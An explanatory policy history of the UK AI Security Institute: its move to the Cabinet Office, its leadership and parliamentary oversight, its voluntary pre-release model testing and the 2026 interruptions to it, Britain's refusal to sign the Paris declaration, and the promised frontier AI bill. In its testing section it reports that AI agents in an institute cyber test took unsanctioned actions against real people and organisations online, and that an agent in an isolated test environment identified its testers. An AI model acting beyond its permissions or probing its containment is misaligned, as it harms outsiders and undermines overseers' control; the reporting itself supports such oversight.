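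Freedom of speech, by contrast, was not among the subjects of the first evaluations. Ruling it out may have been meant to reassure people who feared that a state institute would decide what chatbots may say. The institute still did some research related to politics. In September 2025 it published a study of how people use chatbots for political information, and in December *Science* published a large study of how AI models persuade people.

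### The move to the Cabinet Office

Under Starmer the institute was a directorate of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT). In June 2025 Osborne Clarke's *Government to invest over £2 billion in the UK's AI ecosystem* (2025) said that the institute would receive its £240 million as it became an arm's-length body, which ministers fund but do not run from day to day. This would have fitted ministers' promise to give the institute a statutory footing, but a year later it still described itself as part of DSIT.

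Burnham then abolished DSIT in his first week. The Cabinet Office's *Machinery of Government changes* (2026), published on 22 July, transferred the institute to that department, which coordinates government for the prime minister. Responsibility for AI strategy and the use of AI in the public sector also moved there, and Burnham created an AI Taskforce in the department to direct the government's overall AI policy.

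On 30 November 2026 the footer of the institute's home page and blog still placed it within the "Department of Science, Innovation and Technology", which no longer existed. Journalists and researchers who rely on that description will name the wrong department. The Cabinet Office is the correct one, because its announcement is the formal one and Narayan's duties there include the institute.

Opinions on the reorganisation were divided. Ball (2026) argued in *Burnham's First Week Redraws the Map of UK Tech Governance* that Burnham had scattered responsibility for technology across government. In Raconteur's *Does Burnham’s AI gamble risk UK tech ambition?*, Clifford called the abolition of DSIT "a big mistake" that would waste time, and Hogarth warned that civil servants leave when governments reorganise at random. Raconteur also cited an estimate by the Institute for Government, a think tank,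 that a new department costs at least £15 million to set up, not counting any loss of productivity.

Hogarth's warning carries some weight because his own institute was among the bodies that moved, and it depends on specialists who could earn more elsewhere. But the move also put the institute closer to the prime minister than it had been under Starmer, at a time when cyber-attacks and the behaviour of AI models had come to concern the whole government. Burnham could make the move without asking Parliament because the institute still had no statutory footing.

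### Henry de Zoete and the new leadership

Beaumont replaced Oliver Ilott, the institute's first director, in autumn 2025, according to Transformer's *UK AISI hires ex-GCHQ AI chief as interim director*. In August 2026 Beaumont returned to GCHQ and Henry de Zoete became director, according to UKTN's *AI Security Institute adds new executives to top team* (2026).

De Zoete was Sunak's adviser on AI until July 2024. Oxford Martin School's *Henry de Zoete* credits him with leading the work on the Bletchley summit and the creation of the institute, and he was also one of Britain's lead negotiators for the Seoul summit. He then went to Oxford as an adviser on AI governance. A Labour government has thus put one of the main organisers of the Bletchley agenda in charge of the agenda's most important institution. He had also sat on the board of the Cabinet Office, the institute's new home, from 2020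 to 2024.

Nate Burnikell, the new chief strategy officer, had been at the institute from the beginning, although UKTN described him as joining from elsewhere in government. The UK government's *Nate Burnikell* records that he was head of safety in the taskforce that became the institute, and later led its research teams. When de Zoete and Burnikell (2026) briefed Burnham on the growing risks from AI in *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*, the institute called both of them its "Directors". This probably refers to their seniority, because the August announcement gives only de Zoete the title of director.

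Jade Leung, a former head of governance at OpenAI, had been the institute's chief technology officer since 2024 and was also the prime minister's adviser on AI. The Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026) announced that she was giving up both full-time jobs at the end of September 2026 for personal reasons. She became vice-chair of the institute and security adviser to the AI Taskforce, alongside a part-time fellowship at Stanford University.

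### Answering to Parliament

Parliament has always had to oversee the institute through ministers. In May 2024 Camrose told a member of the House of Lords that the institute reported directly to the technology secretary, who would update Parliament "in the usual way" (Camrose, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2024). The institute would publish its findings where appropriate, but might withhold commercial secrets and anything sensitive or relevant to national security. Kyle promised to keep updating both Houses. Neither arrangement gives members of Parliament a right to question the institute's staff or see its results.

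This makes the institute's willingness to cooperate important, and in 2026 one committee found it inadequate. The Commons Business and Trade Committee was investigating AI, business and the future of work, and in July it asked to meet the institute. On 7 September its chair, the Labour MP Liam Byrne, complained to de Zoete. In *Business and Trade Committee meeting*, Byrne (2026) wrote that the institute had left the request unconfirmed for almost two months, then proposed a date in the party conference recess, when the committee's members would be away. He called the meeting central to the inquiry's evidence and said the institute's handling of the request was "not the way we expect public institutions to work together with Parliament". He asked for a reply by 15 September and sent Narayan a copy. It is unclear whether the committee got its meeting.

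The request may simply have gone astray, since the institute had lost its department that July and changed its director in August. It is also unclear which of three Commons committees should oversee the institute, which could make it easier for the institute to neglect all of them. Committees generally follow departments, and the institute now belongs to the Cabinet Office. Byrne's committee follows the business department, where Narayan has his other job. Onwurah's science committee, which used to scrutinise DSIT, was still writing to Narayan about AI safety that September.

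The institute responded faster to the government's own requests. At the end of November Burnham asked it to publish its letter briefing him on the risks, and it did so the same afternoon. Publishing a finished letter is much easier than arranging a meeting with a committee, and this letter supported what the prime minister was already telling Parliament. A finding that embarrassed him would be a better test of the institute's independence.

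The institute has also been open about a failure of its own. In autumn 2026 it disclosed that AI agents in one of its cyber tests had acted without permission against real people and organisations, and in October it published an analysis of why. But the institute itself decided what to tell the public, and no law required it to tell Parliament anything.

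## Keeping access to unreleased AI models

No law requires AI companies to show the AI Security Institute anything. Pre-deployment testing, in which outsiders evaluate a model before its developer releases it, happens only if the developer agrees. The practice began under Sunak. *Updates on AISI's work*, the index of the institute's blog, dates the first such tests to between October 2023 and February 2024, and in May 2024 the institute described "real engagement" from the leading companies. Labour inherited a working arrangement, which looked secure until September 2026. That month Anthropic released a powerful model without giving it to the British testers, and the press reported that the White House had asked American companies to let US officials test new models first.

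### From agreement to findings

The companies made their general statements at Bletchley, but each test depends on an arrangement between the institute and one developer. The government does not appear to have published the detailed terms, and the 2025 memoranda do not include them. The fullest public account of the procedure is the AI Security Institute's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, from October 2024. It describes a pilot, so some details have probably changed.

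The institute first chooses a model that is likely to match or beat the best existing ones. It uses the computing power spent on training as a rough guide, but admits that this could miss other risky systems. Staff then do as much as they can before the model arrives, because a release may be only days away. They design and review the experiments, decide how to score them and draft the report. They give each company and each exercise a code name, and only people on a named list can see the sensitive details.

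Besides the version that customers will see, the institute asks for one that the developer has not trained to refuse harmful requests. A model that declines to discuss pathogens may still know a lot about them, and anybody who got past the refusals would have that knowledge. The institute also wants to switch safeguards on and off, train the model further on particular tasks, and talk regularly with the developer's engineers. It asks for a guarantee that the developer will not log the tests, since a developer that saw the questions could prepare its next model for them. The institute considers these conditions necessary, but developers may not have granted all of them every time.

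The tests cover the four subjects on the institute's 2023 agenda. In the pilot, they had up to three tiers:

- Automated tests take a few days, or one to two weeks including checks and a report. The model answers questions or works through computer tasks, and software marks most of the results.
- If those tests suggest a jump in a dangerous ability, staff spend one or two weeks trying to draw out more of it by hand.
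- For the most worrying cases, outside experts probe the model for several weeks. The institute may also compare people who use the model with people who have only an internet search engine.

Putting a model through all three could take well over a month, a long time for a company racing a competitor. The institute therefore considered doing most of its testing on an earlier "proxy" version, similar to the one the company would release.

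The AI Security Institute shares its findings with the developer, before the model's release if possible. "They try to fix it, report something back to us," Xander Davies, who runs the red team, said in The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). In 2024 the institute was still working out how to tell developers about findings that touched on national security. Ministers and security officials can also use the results. The institute publishes only some of its findings, and says its work is too sensitive to publish all its methods and research objectives. Some results appear in reports on single models and others only as trends, as in its first Frontier AI Trends Report, which covered models released between 2022 and October 2025.

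If a developer refuses access to an unreleased model, the institute cannot compel it. The institute can wait until the model is released, or test open models, which it can do without permission. In July 2026 it found that two recent open models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. Without early access, the institute would therefore be months behind on cyber risks and unable to warn anyone before a release.

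### What the institute tested under Labour

Ministers said the institute had tested 30 models by January 2026, but it has named far fewer that it saw before release. The entries below come from the institute's blog, ministers and the Cabinet Office.

| Model | Developer | When the testing or access became public | What is known |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, upgraded version | Anthropic | 19 November 2024 | Joint test with the American institute |
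| o1 | OpenAI | 18 December 2024 | Joint test with the American institute |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Anthropic | 26 November 2025 | Checks for misalignment on a pre-release snapshot |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Anthropic | April 2026 | Tests of cyber capabilities |
| Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5 | Anthropic | June 2026 | Early access, used to identify risks |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | September 2026 | Tested before release; a later report covered its conduct in simulated cyber tasks |

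All of these models came from two companies. In May 2026, according to Westminster Brief, a minister called the institute one of the only labs in the world that had "engaged with all the frontier companies" before deployment. But engaging with a company could mean much less than testing its model, and the blog has no report on an unreleased model from Google, Meta or xAI. It also has no report on any named unreleased model between December 2024 and November 2025, though the institute may have tested several in that time and shared the results only with the developers.

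The AI Security Institute's best-known result comes from a simulated 32-step attack on a company's computer network. In April 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete the attack, succeeding in three of ten attempts. The institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* called the model a step up in a field that was already improving quickly. A month later the institute tested a newer version, which succeeded in six of ten attempts. The newer version also completed a second simulation, which no model had finished before, in three of ten attempts. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed the 32-step attack in three of ten attempts.

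With only ten attempts, the rise from three to six could be partly luck, and a simulated network may lack staff who would notice an intruder. But no earlier model had beaten the second simulation, and the institute concluded that its estimates can change significantly with later versions of the same model. This is a problem for testing proxy versions, since a company could hand over one version and release a noticeably more capable one under the same name.

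Ministers used the April result in an open letter to business leaders, reporting that Mythos was substantially more capable at cyber offence than any model the institute had assessed before. They also included the institute's estimate that frontier capabilities were doubling every four months, compared with every eight previously. Early access helped the government warn companies within about a week of Anthropic's announcement.

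The most troubling result came from a cyber test in July 2026. Between 25 and 28 July, the institute ran 122 attempts at two challenges using AI agents, which are models that use software tools to carry out many steps on their own. According to its report of 4 August, quoted by Cyber Daily, agents in ten of the attempts took unsanctioned action on the live internet against real people and organisations. The institute counted 19 such actions, 17 of them by one model. Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* attributed most of them to Anthropic's Mythos 5 and a couple to OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The actions failed and, according to the technical paper quoted by Willison (2026), the institute knew of no real harm.

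Such behaviour occurred in ten of 122 runs, or about 8%, but that rate may not apply to ordinary use. The AI Security Institute's *Incident Report* described the test conditions as "deliberately permissive", with some safety filters disabled and access to the internet. Pinsent Masons, a law firm, noted that the institute had also not told the agents what they were forbidden to do online. The incident is good evidence both that these models could act against outsiders without being told to and that the test was poorly contained.

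Containment matters for access because the institute asks developers for models without their usual protections, and a developer that reads the August report might reasonably want stricter terms. The institute had some warning in April 2026, when it reported that an agent inside one of its isolated test environments had identified the organisation running the test and a human operator. On 1 October it announced security changes and acknowledged that work remained. RUSI (2026), a paper from the Royal United Services Institute, a defence think tank, sets out the risks of different forms of outside access to closed models and ways to reduce them.

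### Whether testing changed any product

Davies said that developers "actually strengthen their system with us". The Star also reported that the institute had found major safety gaps in every leading model it tested, including Claude and Google's Gemini. Narayan told Parliament in a written answer on 27 March 2026 that testing had identified many vulnerabilities in the developers' models. In the UK government's December 2025 announcement of the first trends report, he had said the aim was to find and fix weaknesses before people used the systems widely.

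Anthropic and OpenAI have also discussed this work publicly. In *How we’re working with frontier AI developers to improve model security*, published in September 2025, the AI Security Institute welcomed their accounts and said its specialists were working closely with the companies to strengthen safeguards. The evidence that testing led to repairs therefore comes from both the institute and the companies. But they all benefit from appearing to cooperate successfully, and outsiders cannot see how many weaknesses the companies left unfixed.

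Repairing a safeguard is also a smaller change than delaying or cancelling a release. No company appears to have said publicly that a British test led it to delay or cancel one. The tests can still be useful, since better safeguards can reduce many dangers, but it is unclear what a company would do if the institute found a danger that could not be fixed quickly.

### How access was interrupted in 2026

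American export law affected the institute's work before any company refused it a model. In June 2026 Anthropic released one new model in two forms. Fable 5 was for general use and had extra safeguards, while Mythos 5 was for a few trusted partners and had some of those safeguards lifted. On 12 June the US Commerce Department told the company that it needed a licence before giving any foreign person access to either, including its own foreign staff. *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026) traced the decision to an Amazon researcher's warning about a way round Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic could not quickly separate its users by nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone.

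On 16 June a minister told the House of Lords that the institute had been one of a handful of organisations with access to Mythos and Fable before their release. By then the order covered foreigners everywhere, and Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) noted that this included cyber defenders in partner countries. The institute presumably lost access to both models along with everybody else. The Commerce Department exempted some trusted partners on 26 June and, according to Mondaq's *Government Restrictions On Access To AI*, lifted the restrictions on 30 June. The institute was using Mythos 5 again by late July.

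The controls lasted less than three weeks but set a precedent. Mondaq's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models* explained that the department had not previously treated access to an AI model as an export. Reddie called the department's legal authority unsettled, but Anthropic complied. The American government had stopped foreigners from using a model that their own government's testers had already examined.

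The next interruption concerned a single model, Anthropic's Mythos 5.1, which launched on 1 September for a restricted group of partners. The Financial Times reported that Anthropic had not given the model to the institute beforehand, though comparable American organisations had received it. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*, the newspaper believed this was the first time a developer had withheld a major model from the institute before launch. The newspaper also reported that unnamed British officials feared a wider protectionist shift among American companies.

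The Cabinet Office did not deny the report. In ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, a spokesperson replied that the institute still worked closely with Anthropic and had just tested GPT-6 Astra before its public release. The institute's nationality explains Anthropic's refusal better than the institute's mistake does, even though the refusal came four weeks after the report on the 122 runs. Anthropic's launch announcement, quoted in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026), said the model was "only available to a set of U.S. organizations" and that the company was working with the American government to widen access. OpenAI had also let the institute test Astra after the incident.

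De Zoete acknowledged the loss that month in a letter to Byrne, the chair of the Business and Trade Committee. According to ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, he wrote that Anthropic had made clear that no organisation outside the United States had Mythos 5.1. He added that the institute spoke with its industry partners every day. Mint quoted his assurance that trusted relationships let the institute test models representing "industry-wide capability jumps". This is a lower standard than testing every frontier model, and it leaves open who decides which models qualify.

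On 24 September Politico reported that the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with the institute until American authorities had tested them. An unnamed British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg the next day, according to Business Standard, but in its public statement the British government mentioned only close cooperation with Washington and the companies. OpenAI declined to comment to Bloomberg. The news was embarrassing for Burnham, who had spent that week at the United Nations promoting the institute as a leader in AI safety.

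The original report described the request as one for American officials to test first and the British afterwards, though the press later called it a ban or a block. An unnamed American official told Politico that testing in this order had been "our policy with every new frontier model". The British had tested Astra only weeks earlier, which could fit that account if American testers had already finished with it. Testing second can be as bad as not testing at all if the American review ends the day before a launch, because the British testers then have one day for work that the institute's own plan spreads over weeks.

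The Telegraph reported on 11 October that Washington had reversed its request. Butcher (2026), in *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban*, wrote that, according to the newspaper, the institute had regained access to unreleased models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind after Narayan lobbied for it behind the scenes. The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026), carrying a Reuters report, said that representatives of Trump, OpenAI and Anthropic had not immediately responded to requests for comment.

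The next day Narayan confirmed part of this in a speech at Imperial College London. He said the institute had resumed testing frontier models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon, Infosecurity Magazine reported. The word "resumed" amounts to an official admission that some testing had stopped. But Politico's report had named only OpenAI and Anthropic, so his one example, a Google model, does not show that those two companies were sharing their models again. It is also unclear whether the institute ever received Mythos 5.1.

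*Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) puts the interruption at 17 days, the time between the two newspaper reports. Mythos 5.1 had been out since 1 September, so the gap for that model was at least 40 days. The two governments had promised a year earlier, in the Technology Prosperity Deal, to work together on measuring models, but the deal did not prevent the interruption.

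### A voluntary arrangement or a legal power

The main argument for the voluntary arrangement is that it can give testers deeper access. An Act of Parliament could require a company to hand over a model, but it would be harder to make the company's engineers explain how to get the best out of it or warn testers about a weakness they had not asked about. Parliament could list the versions and tools that a company must provide, but the list would soon be out of date. Companies might also send lawyers to meetings where they now send researchers, especially if a bad test result could lead to a penalty.

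The arrangement is weak because a developer can end it at any time, for any reason. Ed Newton-Rex, a campaigner on AI and creators' rights, argued in September that an institute that relies on voluntary cooperation "has no teeth", and called for compulsory independent testing. Keegan McBride of the Tony Blair Institute, a think tank, considered it "unserious" for a British AI strategy to rely on the state-run institute for more than another two years, because the US government increasingly treats its lead in AI as a security asset. Access may also depend on disputes unrelated to AI. Preston Byrne, an American lawyer, suggested that Britain would get earlier access if it regulated online speech less.

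A legal power would have helped less in 2026 than Newton-Rex's argument implies. During the June restrictions, a company that obeyed a British demand for Mythos 5 would have broken American law. In early September, Anthropic was offering Mythos 5.1 only to American organisations, so a British duty to submit models before releasing them in Britain would not have applied. Parliament could instead impose the duty on any company that does business in Britain. That would cover Anthropic, which also works for the British government, but the company might sell less in Britain rather than defy Washington.

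The White House request is the strongest argument for a statute. The public evidence suggests that it had no legal force, and the companies it concerned also sell their models in Britain. If British law had required OpenAI and Anthropic to submit new models, they would have had a reason to refuse the White House, or at least to ask the two governments to settle the conflict. A statute would also be easier to enforce against Google DeepMind, which is based in London, although its American parent would still have to obey American law.

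Cavanaugh and Camilleri wanted the institute to depend less on early access. They proposed that it help British testing firms grow, set requirements for government buyers and study ways to verify what AI systems are doing. Some other countries' institutes already use Inspect, its open-source testing software. The institute could do this work even when a company or the US government denied it access, but ministers would not learn from it what an unreleased model can do. Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, thought that losing access would also affect other countries, because the institute has more capacity than its American counterpart.

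When an MP asked in July 2025 whether the institute would get statutory powers, Feryal Clark, then the AI minister, replied that expert regulators should regulate most AI systems at the point of use. That approach can work for a hospital's diagnostic tool, but pre-deployment testing happens before a system is in use. Ministers later had a draft plan to make testing compulsory but had not introduced a bill by early December 2026. If Washington makes the same request again, the institute will have to rely on the companies' goodwill and a minister's lobbying, as it did in October.

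## The refusal to sign the Paris declaration in February 2025

On 11 February 2025 the British government declined to sign the final statement of the AI Action Summit in Paris, the third meeting in the series that Sunak had started at Bletchley. Dozens of countries signed the statement, which created no legal duties. Ministers could have done the same, with or without publishing a statement of reservations.

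Signing would have kept Britain alongside France and most of the Bletchley countries, but it would have meant endorsing a text that ministers considered inadequate. Signing with a statement of reservations would have recorded their complaints, though it might have irritated the hosts and drawn little notice. Declining was the clearest protest but also the easiest to misread, because the United States refused on the same day.

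### The summit and its statement

Emmanuel Macron, the French president, hosted the summit on 10 and 11 February with Narendra Modi, India's prime minister, as co-host. Participants came from more than 100 countries. Starmer chose not to attend, and Kyle represented Britain, according to Alliance News' *UK appears not to have signed leaders' declaration at AI summit*. The United States sent its vice-president, JD Vance.

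The declaration is called the Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet. The version published by the Prime Minister of Canada (2025) lists 58 countries, the European Union and the African Union Commission as signatories. They include 22 of the 28 countries that agreed the Bletchley Declaration, among them China, India and Japan. The six not listed are Britain, the United States, Israel, Saudi Arabia, the Philippines and Türkiye. The list may have grown. Reuters' *US, Britain have not signed Paris AI summit declaration* reported that the French presidency thought more countries might sign, and in July the Earl of Effingham, a Conservative peer, put the total at 61.

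The signatories agreed on six priorities: wider access to AI, trustworthy systems, innovation without market concentration, good effects on jobs, environmental sustainability and better international coordination. The statement also announces a platform to support AI projects in the public interest, a network of observatories to study AI's effects on work, and an observatory with the International Energy Agency to study AI's energy use. Most of this concerns who benefits from AI and how it affects the environment, whereas Bletchley had concentrated on the risks from the most capable models.

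| Subject | Bletchley Declaration, 2023 | Paris statement, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Severe risks | Possible "catastrophic" harm from misuse or loss of control; special concern about cyber security and biotechnology | No mention of catastrophic harm, weapons or loss of control; a promise to keep addressing risks to the integrity of information |
| Testing | Developers of unusually powerful systems have a strong responsibility for safety, including through testing; countries should develop ways to evaluate models | No clause on testing frontier models; "audit" appears once, in a list of work the public-interest programme will support |
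| National security | Does not use the term, but covers several threats to it | Does not use the term; calls for AI to be "safe, secure and trustworthy" |
| Governance | National policies that may differ, a "pro-innovation and proportionate" approach and further summits | Support for a UN dialogue on AI governance and an international scientific panel; existing efforts should not overlap |

The statement Britain refused to sign praises Britain's own work, calling the Bletchley and Seoul summits "essential" to international cooperation on AI safety. However, the signatories only "note" the voluntary commitments made at those summits, and do not mention whether the companies that signed at Seoul had published their safety frameworks on time.

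The declaration's wording was nearly final before the Paris summit. EU member states had unanimously approved it by the evening of 6 February, according to the Council of the European Union's *End of Written Procedure* (2025). The next day the Council sent them the text "to be adopted" at the summit, with a small change to the title. Downing Street said it had worked with the French throughout, so British officials had presumably seen much the same draft and are unlikely to have refused to sign because the text surprised them.

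### The reasons London and Washington gave

Downing Street's spokesman said the statement "did not reflect the UK's policy positions on opportunity and security" (LBC, *UK did not sign AI communique over ‘opportunity and security’ concerns*, 2025). He said it lacked "practical clarity on global governance" and did not properly address the harder questions AI raised for national security. He added, "This isn't about the US." A government spokesperson said Britain agreed with much of the statement (BBC, *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration*).

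Kyle gave the Commons a narrower explanation the next day. Onwurah, the chair of the science committee, asked him to elaborate on the concerns about governance and national security. According to Hansard's *Commons Chamber* (2025), he answered that Britain had wanted to raise security at the summit and that the issue had "prevented us from signing the overall agreement", but he did not mention governance. Pressed again later, he said that the government would put Britain's interests first in "a few areas" and that a couple of other countries had not signed either.

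Downing Street had mostly objected to what the declaration left out, but the minister for AI objected to something in it. She said there were "areas within the agreement that we didn't quite agree with" (Figueiredo and Hersey, 2025, *UK just ‘didn't agree' with parts of AI summit declaration, minister says*). Both explanations could be true, but neither she nor Downing Street identified a sentence that Britain could not accept.

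The American government gave no immediate reason for its own refusal. The best public guide to its reasons is the speech Vance gave in Paris that day, transcribed in Roll Call's *JD Vance Addresses the AI Action Summit in Paris* (2025). He said he had come to talk about opportunity and was "not here, this morning, to talk about AI safety". He promised that American AI would remain the world's "gold standard", free of ideological bias and good for workers, and warned that excessive regulation could kill the industry as it was taking off. He criticised European rules on online content and privacy, and said America would not accept foreign governments "tightening the screws" on its technology companies.

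Vance thought governments were too cautious about AI, while Britain complained that the statement did too little about AI's dangers. Law Gazette reported that the United States and Britain had refused "apparently for contrary reasons". Their positions overlapped in part, since Downing Street also spoke of opportunity and Vance also spoke of security, warning other countries against working with authoritarian regimes that used AI for surveillance and military intelligence. China had signed the Paris statement, but that can hardly have been a British objection in principle, since Britain and China had both agreed to the Bletchley Declaration.

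Britain did join other agreements at the summit. Kyle listed four for the Commons:

- a coalition for environmentally sustainable AI;
- a network of observatories on AI and work;
- a statement on cyber security, agreed with France;
- a statement on AI and gender, part of an international partnership against online harassment and abuse.

The coalition launched with 91 partners, including 37 technology companies and ten countries, according to the French Ministry for Ecological Transition's *New Coalition aims to put Artificial Intelligence on a more sustainable path* (2025). The coalition and the network on work pursue two of the main statement's priorities, so Britain evidently had no general objection to either subject.

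### Loyalty to Bletchley, deference to Washington or protection of growth

If Britain declined to sign because the text was weak on security, it was keeping to the Bletchley agenda. The Paris statement supports this explanation, because it leaves out nearly everything that distinguished the 2023 declaration from a general text on responsible technology. Kyle's renaming of the institute three days later also fits a government that wanted to talk about security, and ministers kept giving the same reasons for months.

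The government never made those reasons more precise. In a written answer on 26 February, Lord Vallance, the science minister, repeated the Downing Street wording when a peer asked whether Britain would suggest amendments. In April Baroness Kramer, a Liberal Democrat, asked him which words the government had wanted to remove. He offered to write to her with "the precise details", according to Parallel Parliament's *AI* (2025), but no such letter appears to be public. In a public letter in July, Twycross (2025), the minister for gambling and heritage, answered Effingham's question with the same two complaints in almost the same words.

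The complaint about governance is also hard to reconcile with Britain's enthusiasm for the 2023 Bletchley declaration, which was no more practical. The Paris statement at least names two international bodies that its signatories want to set up. The complaint about national security is stronger, because the Bletchley declaration covered the subject without using the term. But if the omission was the problem, ministers could have signed the statement and published their own paragraph on national security. There is no public evidence that they considered this.

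Suspicion that Britain was following Washington arose before the decision was official. Alliance News mentioned reports that Britain would refuse to sign after the Americans raised concerns about the wording, which included the phrase "sustainable and inclusive AI". Starmer had reason to avoid a quarrel with President Trump that week, because Trump had just decided to put tariffs on steel and aluminium, including Britain's. The BBC understood that Britain would not immediately retaliate. In the University of Oxford's *Paris AI Summit misses opportunity for global AI governance*, the Oxford professor John Tasioulas attributed the refusal partly to strategic alignment with the United States.

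The government repeatedly denied that it was copying the Trump administration. Alex Norris, another minister, said that it made decisions "based on what's best for the British people", according to LBC's *Refusal to sign AI declaration was ‘based on what’s best’* (2025). Downing Street claimed not to know the American reasons or position, according to City AM's *UK and US refuse to sign AI summit agreement*. Such denials would be expected whether or not they were true, so the agreements Britain did sign that week are better evidence. It joined a coalition on sustainable AI and endorsed a statement on gender, which a government anxious to copy the Trump administration would have had little reason to do. Still, those agreements attracted far less attention than the leaders' statement, so signing them did less to strain relations with Washington.

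City AM reported that on 10 February, the day before the refusal, Kyle said Britain was still negotiating. The EU's members had already approved their text, so Britain may have been asking for changes that France would not make so late. Or it may have been waiting to see what the Americans did. A copy of the changes Britain requested would largely settle the question, but ministers have not published one.

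The remaining explanation is that the government wanted to protect its growth policy, which would explain the word "opportunity" in Downing Street's statement. Kyle had published the Action Plan only four weeks earlier. He told the Commons that companies he met in Paris were "genuinely excited" about it. The declaration covered several subjects that could be awkward for the plan, including energy use, market concentration and intellectual property. The government was still consulting on AI and copyright, and that consultation closed on 25 February. UKAI, a trade body for AI businesses, welcomed the refusal and asked how environmental responsibility could be balanced with the industry's growing need for energy. Queen Mary University of London's *The UK in the AI regulation debate* also connected the refusal to Labour's pursuit of growth, and said many people saw it as a reversal of the party's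 earlier plan to regulate.

The declaration would not have obliged Britain to turn down a data centre or change its copyright law. It made thriving innovation one of its six priorities, and France, India, Japan and the United Arab Emirates all signed it while seeking AI investment. Growth policy may have made ministers less willing to sign, but it does not explain why the declaration was worse for Britain than for those four countries.

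The American refusal probably mattered most to Britain's choice between declining and signing with reservations. The declaration was weak on security, which gave ministers a respectable reason not to sign. But without the Americans, Britain would have been the most prominent country not to sign at a summit hosted by a close ally, in a series Britain had founded. Once Washington was also refusing, Britain would not stand out as much by declining, and it risked annoying Trump by signing. This is an inference from the timing and the incentives, and it does not depend on anybody in Washington having asked Britain to refuse.

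### Lost credibility or an empty text

Andrew Dudfield of Full Fact, a fact-checking charity, said that the refusal risked undercutting Britain's "hard-won credibility" on safe and ethical AI. The charity made the same charge in the title of its press release, *UK's failure to sign AI Action statement undermines credibility* (2025). Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute found it "difficult to pinpoint" what the government disagreed with. This lack of clarity is also damaging, because a protest works only if other governments can tell what would satisfy the protester.

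Ministers replied that Britain's standing depended on its work. When Kramer questioned him, Vallance called the AI Security Institute one of the most prominent actors in the field, and Baroness Lloyd of Effra was still citing it as a source of British leadership in June 2026. This is a fair answer about technical reputation, because the institute's tests do not depend on a signature in Paris. It is a weaker answer to Dudfield, who was talking about whether other countries would trust Britain to lead them. If Britain stayed close to Washington partly to protect the institute's access to models, that did not work. When the tests were interrupted in 2026, the obstacle came from the United States and an American company.

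Some of the statement's harshest critics wanted it to do more for safety. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, said that all the statement offered on achieving safety was an open and inclusive process, "which is completely meaningless". Carroll (2025) quoted him in *Why the UK didn't sign up to global AI agreement* and also spoke to Carsten Jung of the Institute for Public Policy Research, a think tank. Jung listed dangers that he thought governments had to manage together, such as AI that helps terrorists make biological weapons or escapes its operators' control.

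Tasioulas disagreed about what such a statement was for. He welcomed the move away from Bletchley's emphasis on existential threats and towards human rights, inclusion, sustainability and the future of work. The text had some substance on those subjects, since it came with new observatories and a public-interest programme. Russell's criticism holds for frontier safety, where the signatories added no test, threshold or deadline to what they had agreed before. That criticism supports Britain's complaint about the text more than its refusal to sign, because signing a statement with so little in it would have committed Britain to very little.

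### What the refusal changed

The refusal had little measurable effect. It did not change Britain's legal rights or duties. As a UN member, Britain could still take part in the UN dialogue and follow the work of the scientific panel, and Vallance promised that it would be "an active and eager participant" in future summits. The refusal did not commit ministers to any position at the next summit, in India in 2026. The institute's tests and the international scientific report also continued.

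The refusal damaged the idea of a common text. At Bletchley, Britain had persuaded the United States, China and the European Union to agree on what was dangerous about frontier AI. Fifteen months later China and the EU signed a statement that hardly mentioned those dangers, and Britain did not sign it or a stronger one with anybody else. Kyle could have published the paragraph on national security that he wanted and invited other governments to support it, but there is no sign that he did. In her July letter Twycross wrote that any British AI law "must fit within a broader global approach to AI security", which left the promised bill partly dependent on an international agreement that did not yet exist.

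Only internal papers could show how much of this ministers intended. The drafts exchanged with Paris would show whether Britain asked for stronger language on security and whether France refused it. Advice to Kyle and Starmer might show whether they considered a statement of reservations and when they decided against signing. Any messages between London and Washington that week would show whether American officials pressed Britain to refuse or whether ministers guessed what Washington would prefer.

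## Writing the promised frontier AI bill, 2024 to 2026

Labour began promising a law on powerful AI models more than a year before it took office. In June 2023 Starmer told London Tech Week, an industry conference, that "foundation AI needs regulation", the New Statesman (2023) reported. Foundation models are large general-purpose systems that companies adapt for many products. Starmer wanted an overarching framework that went further than the principles the Conservatives were discussing.

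Labour made its most demanding form of the promise on the day the Bletchley summit closed. According to LBC's *Labour vows to force firms developing powerful AI to meet requirements* (2023), the party would "urgently" introduce binding rules requiring companies to report before training any model above a certain level of capability and putting their safety tests under independent oversight. Kyle, then Labour's technology spokesman, mocked Sunak as "inaction man" for declining to hurry. The following February, he pointed out to Donelan in the Commons that the United States and the European Union already had mandatory reporting, and asked why she was waiting for a Labour government to keep the country safe (Parallel Parliament's *Oral Answers to Questions* (2024)).

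By the election campaign, Kyle was proposing something closer to the existing arrangement. On 12 June 2024 he said that Labour did not want to disrupt the voluntary code, according to *Labour promises to get tougher on AI safety* (Davies, 2024). A Labour government would require frontier companies to release their safety data and would hold new entrants to the same standards. It would also put the institute on a statutory footing, with its existence and duties set out in an Act of Parliament. Davies's account of the speech does not mention a duty to report before training.

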